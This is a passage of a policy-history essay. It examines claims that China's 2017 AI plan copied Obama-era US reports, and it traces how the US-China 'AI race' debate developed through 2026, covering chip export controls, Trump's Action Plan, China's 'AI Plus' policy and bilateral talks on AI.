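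In the same commentary by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that the science ministry, whose influence was declining, had driven the plan to stay relevant. The plan links AI to almost every other major science programme. Laskai agreed, and saw the ministry as taking back influence from the national academies, whose scientists had been setting the AI research agenda. That would explain how the Academy of Engineering's ideas ended up in a plan that the ministry was to run.

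These readings are persuasive about the plan's purpose and administrative arrangements, but they do not rule out American influence. A ministry that wants a larger role can use a rival country's strategy to argue for one, and Creemers himself noted that China had long acquired foreign know-how while developing its own. The readings also do not explain the new attention to ethics and safety, which would not obviously result from central planning or a contest between ministries.

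### Copying, prompting or parallel response

The two governments' policies are similar mostly because both governments saw rapid progress in deep learning and heavy investment by companies, and they responded separately with the usual tools of science policy. China had adopted three of the four policies on the checklist before the White House published its first report. The parts of the 2017 plan that closely follow another text follow a Chinese one.

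The evidence that the American reports prompted China's plan is circumstantial but fairly good. Chinese officials watched American policy, the State Council cited foreign strategies as a reason to act, and AI became a higher priority for the government in the months after the White House reports. AlphaGo and the Academy of Engineering were also moving China toward a plan, so the American reports may have hastened one that China would have written anyway. Kania came closer to this view in February 2018, when she described American policy as "seemingly the impetus" for the plan in the New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*.

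The evidence for copying is weak, and the published texts do not support the claim that China's policies were "practically cribbed" from the United States. The drafters may have borrowed from the White House on ethics, safety and employment, and an early draft or an account by one of them could still show that they did.

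## How the essay's account fared in the American debate from 2017 to 2026

### The first months

Allen soon stopped using the claim that China had copied American policy. In his December 2017 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he left out the White House reports and traced the Chinese plan to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. He also complained that people in the military and Silicon Valley still repeated the "tired cliché" that China could only copy, but he meant technology rather than policy, so he was not contradicting the essay.

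Allen's warning had also become stronger. In September he and Kania had written that China's success remained to be seen. By December he thought Chinese dominance in AI and its military uses was "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively. Most of his evidence was the same, including the proposed NSF cut, Baidu's speech recognition and the $150 billion for chips. He added a warning from Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, that America's unchallenged technological supremacy was over. He also wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, but the State Council's date for overall leadership was 2030, and its 2025 goal covered only some technologies.

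That month, Kania wrote an article for Defense One about how China would carry out the plan, *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017). She counted 15 central agencies and a growing number of local governments working on the plan. She described China's leaders as "no longer content to copy Western technologies" and the contest as the latest round of "great-power competition".

The comparison with Obama's reports reappeared in February 2018 in Cade Metz's New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*. Metz found the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the reports and wrote that China "seemed to mimic" them. He also reported that American AI experts thought the Trump White House had done little to follow up on the reports. These are the essay's two main claims, and Kania was one of Metz's sources, describing American policy as the apparent impetus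 for China's plan. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, who was then running OSTP while it still had no director, insisted that worries about the administration's approach were unfounded.

### Who cited the essay

Web searches found no congressional hearings, commission reports, congressional research or academic papers that cite the essay. Such searches easily miss footnotes, especially in books, so some citations may exist, but the essay was clearly not a standard reference.

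The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a long briefing for Congress, does not cite the essay in any of its 218 notes, although it came out less than eight months after the essay and covered much of the same ground. It does cite other work by Allen and Kania, including Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, which it cites repeatedly, Allen's 2017 study with Taniel Chan, and an article about Vladimir Putin that Allen had written for CNN.

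Some of the essay's material therefore reached Congress by another route. The Congressional Research Service took the example of Google's limits on military work from Allen and Chan, and the judgement that China's development of military AI owed much to observing American plans for defence innovation from Kania. This judgement is narrower than the essay's idea and concerns the armed forces rather than the 2017 plan.

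The briefing also contains a serious misreading of the plan. According to the briefing, China intended to lead the world in AI investment by 2030 and would spend more than $150 billion of public money. That sum was the State Council's target for the size of the core AI industry, not a promise to spend.

American alarm about China's AI also had sources older than the essay. At a Senate hearing in November 2016, eight months before the Chinese plan, Senator Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia. In August 2017, Wired wrote about a global AI arms race among superpowers. In early September, Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Allen's CNN article about the remark appeared three days before the essay. Schmidt spoke that November, after the essay. When the Congressional Research Service wrote that analysts were describing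 a "Sputnik moment", it cited the Wired article and a report of remarks by Schmidt and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work.

Kania became a regular witness in Washington. In her July 2018 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*, she argued that China was trying to exploit American innovation and that its own advances posed a longer-term challenge (Kania, 2018). In June 2019 she and Jeffrey Ding testified at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019), which advises Congress. Her translations and her long report on the Chinese military are more likely reasons for these invitations than her short op-ed with Allen.

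### American policy from 2019 to 2025

The Trump administration took up much of the Obama research agenda in 2019. On 11 February the president signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directing agencies to prioritize AI research, widen access to data and computing, develop technical standards and train workers. The National Science and Technology Council then updated the 2016 research plan. It kept all seven strategies because researchers and companies had said each part was still relevant, and it paid more attention to trustworthy AI and partnerships with business.

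Allen and Kania's complaint that Washington was failing to carry out its own policy became much weaker within a year and a half. The policy analyst Adam Thierer went further and argued that Trump had mostly continued Obama's approach, according to *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024). That is fair for research but less so for workers, because the order's education and training measures were a small part of what the White House had recommended for them in December 2016.

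In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, said China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2017 Allen and Kania had worried about research money and the Pentagon's ties with technology companies, but they had not discussed the Pentagon's own spending on AI or suggested export controls.

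In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The restrictions aimed to slow China down, unlike the policies in the essay, which were meant to help the United States do better. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, one of the people behind the restrictions was Jason Matheny, who had helped to lead the work on Obama's research plan. Allen had predicted in his 2019 report for CNAS that chips would probably be the main focus of national competition in AI outside military uses.

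By then, some officials were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the White House had expected in 2016 to be decades away. They feared the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. The commission that had heard Kania in 2019 proposed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, as Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported. Allen and Kania had not discussed AGI in their essay.

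Biden also acted on the risks of AI with an executive order in October 2023, which required developers of large, high-risk models to test them for dangerous behaviour and report to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, was one of its three authors, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this with the space race. Even a broadly favourable review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, described the opening as "Full Racing Mindset".

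The parts of the essay about rivalry and investment fared much better than the parts about jobs and shared risks. Allen had dropped jobs and shared risks from his own article by December 2017. The risks returned to American policy under Biden, but *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, noted that Trump's 2025 plan moved away from Biden's safeguards against harm towards removing regulation and building infrastructure.

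### The playbook in reverse

Eight years after Allen and Kania accused China of using "the Obama playbook", a writer for The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs, said that Washington had taken "a page from the China playbook". *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) compared the plan with China's policy since 2017 and does not mention the essay. Both governments wanted to secure the whole AI supply chain and to get businesses, public bodies and the rest of society to use AI quickly. The writer also likened the American plan's repeated praise of Trump to Chinese officials' habit of citing Xi Jinping.

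Its main point is that the United States had adopted an industrial policy, in which the government builds up a chosen industry. Chinese planners wanted to develop data, algorithms, computing power and talent. The Action Plan covered the first three. It largely avoided talent, one of the four items on Allen and Kania's checklist, because university funding and visas for foreign specialists divided Trump's supporters.

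This comparison has the same weakness as Allen and Kania's, because governments that want a strong AI industry tend to choose similar policies whether or not they copy each other. The Diplomat traced many of the American measures to Biden and thought any president would probably have backed exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies. The American plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, is better evidence of Chinese influence. The article described this support as a response to Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, also found the two governments converging on open models, faster adoption, exports, and ways of managing risk that do not hold back development. It described the convergence as new, which fits a response to recent events better than a long history of copying.

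### The case for a race

The 2017 plan is good evidence of rivalry, since the State Council described AI in it as a focus of international competition. Xi repeated the plan's main aims to the Politburo in October 2018 and said China must hold the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Allen reported that a Tsinghua University study referred to a race of "two giants". Chinese leaders also thought AI might let their armed forces skip a stage of development and threaten expensive American ships and aircraft with cheaper systems.

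Many Americans concluded that China was catching up or would soon be ahead. William Carter, a technology policy specialist, testified that competition was "neck-and-neck". He pointed out that Chinese researchers published the most papers on AI, though American papers still drew more citations. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center put China on course to overtake the United States within a decade because of its size, data collection and national determination, but said a national effort could still prevent this.

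*Two Loops* (March 2026), by staff of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China could gain an industrial advantage even if American chip controls succeeded in limiting the training of its largest models. This more recent argument does not depend on papers or on AGI. According to the report, Chinese factories that use AI produce data about physical work, which companies can use to improve their systems, and open models reduce the computing power a factory needs.

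This is a strong argument for taking Chinese competition seriously, but it gives weaker support to the idea of a race that one side wins. A Chinese lead in factory automation can grow, shrink or coexist with an American lead in something else. The idea that one side can win comes mostly from the belief that AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage.

### The critics

Some specialists objected early to the claim that China was already ahead. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called reports that China had "surpassed" the United States unfounded. China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, compared with many dozens in the United States, and its companies ran their AI on foreign chips.

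Triolo and Goodrich also examined Beijing's ability to carry out a plan, which Allen and Kania had most admired. The bureaucracy moved quickly. By November 2017 an office under the science ministry was coordinating 15 other agencies, and Pan Yunhe, whose AI 2.0 proposal had shaped the plan, was leading an advisory committee. Shanghai and other cities were publishing their own plans. But the ministry's most visible step was to give four companies lead roles in areas where they were already working, such as driverless cars and medical imaging. They concluded that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. Earlier national campaigns for big data and the internet of things had faded.

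Their findings on chips are a particular problem for the essay. China's national chip fund was part of the investment that Allen and Kania had cited as evidence of the country's commitment, but it had put no money into Chinese makers of microprocessors or reprogrammable chips. Its one investment in graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train most AI, went to a firm whose technology was at least ten years behind. Private investors were more enthusiastic. By one estimate, Chinese companies received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, while American companies received 38 percent.

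Ding took a similar view, concluding in his 2019 testimony that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI technology. The testimony, available as CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, compared the two countries by their scientific resources and results, by the layers of the industry from chips to applications, and by branches of AI such as computer vision. He had already warned, in his study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the 2017 plan was "not the be-all and end-all" of Chinese strategy.

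Allen's own views changed after his four trips to China in 2018. In his report for CNAS, he described a "large" distance between most American commentary on China's AI and what he now believed were the facts. He still thought China's leaders wanted to lead the world in AI and that its military was pursuing the technology aggressively, but he gave far more space to Chinese weaknesses than before. According to the Tsinghua study, China had 977 of the world's top AI specialists and the United States had 5,518. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors. The Chinese company DJI, which dominated the consumer drone market, developed its flight software in California. With this much dependence on its rival, China does not look much like the Soviet Union, to which Allen had compared it in 2017.

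A 2026 article in Transformer made a different criticism, that companies benefit from talk of a race by using China to argue for whatever they already wanted. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the 2025 Action Plan. Citing the same rivalry, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

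Commercial motives do not make the claim false, and the article acknowledges that some people sincerely believe it. Its author also discloses that Transformer's main funder supported CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article dates American fears of losing an AI race to the Chinese plan of 2017. That is slightly late, since Cruz gave his warning in 2016. Its more important argument is that Washington misunderstood what China was trying to do.

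### What "AI Plus" says about China's aims

The State Council published its "AI Plus" instructions in August 2025, about five weeks after Trump's Action Plan. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, treated the two as comparable because both are high-level guides for government departments to carry out. But the Chinese document is about using AI across the economy, and the publication Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but says only that the country will "explore" development paths for it.

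The researcher Kyle Chan gave Congress the same reading in April 2026, testifying that China's policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and services, rather than AGI (Chan 2026). He named the 2017 plan and "AI Plus" as examples of this approach. Transformer also pointed out that Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

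This is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese government was not racing towards AGI in 2025, though a government could keep such a project secret, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. The rivalry that Allen and Kania described does not depend on such a race. They wrote about economic and military power, and a country can pursue both by using AI widely in its factories and armed forces.

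### The talks of 2026

Allen and Kania hoped that the two countries might learn from each other about AI's risks, but the idea received little attention for years. Chinese officials had raised the subject with Allen in 2018. At a conference in Beijing that July, Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, called for cooperation to prevent AI from becoming a threat to mankind. Rhetoric about an AI race did not help. The American Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that one Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

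After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

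The wording matters because Allen found in 2018 that China, while telling the United Nations it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, defined them so narrowly that the ban would have stopped almost nothing. An oral promise of human involvement lets each government decide what human involvement means. Many in Washington also still see the talks in terms of the rivalry with China. Daniel Remler, writing for CNAS, where Allen and Kania were fellows in 2017, argued that the United States should treat the dialogue as part of that competition if it wants to keep its lead and make progress on safety.
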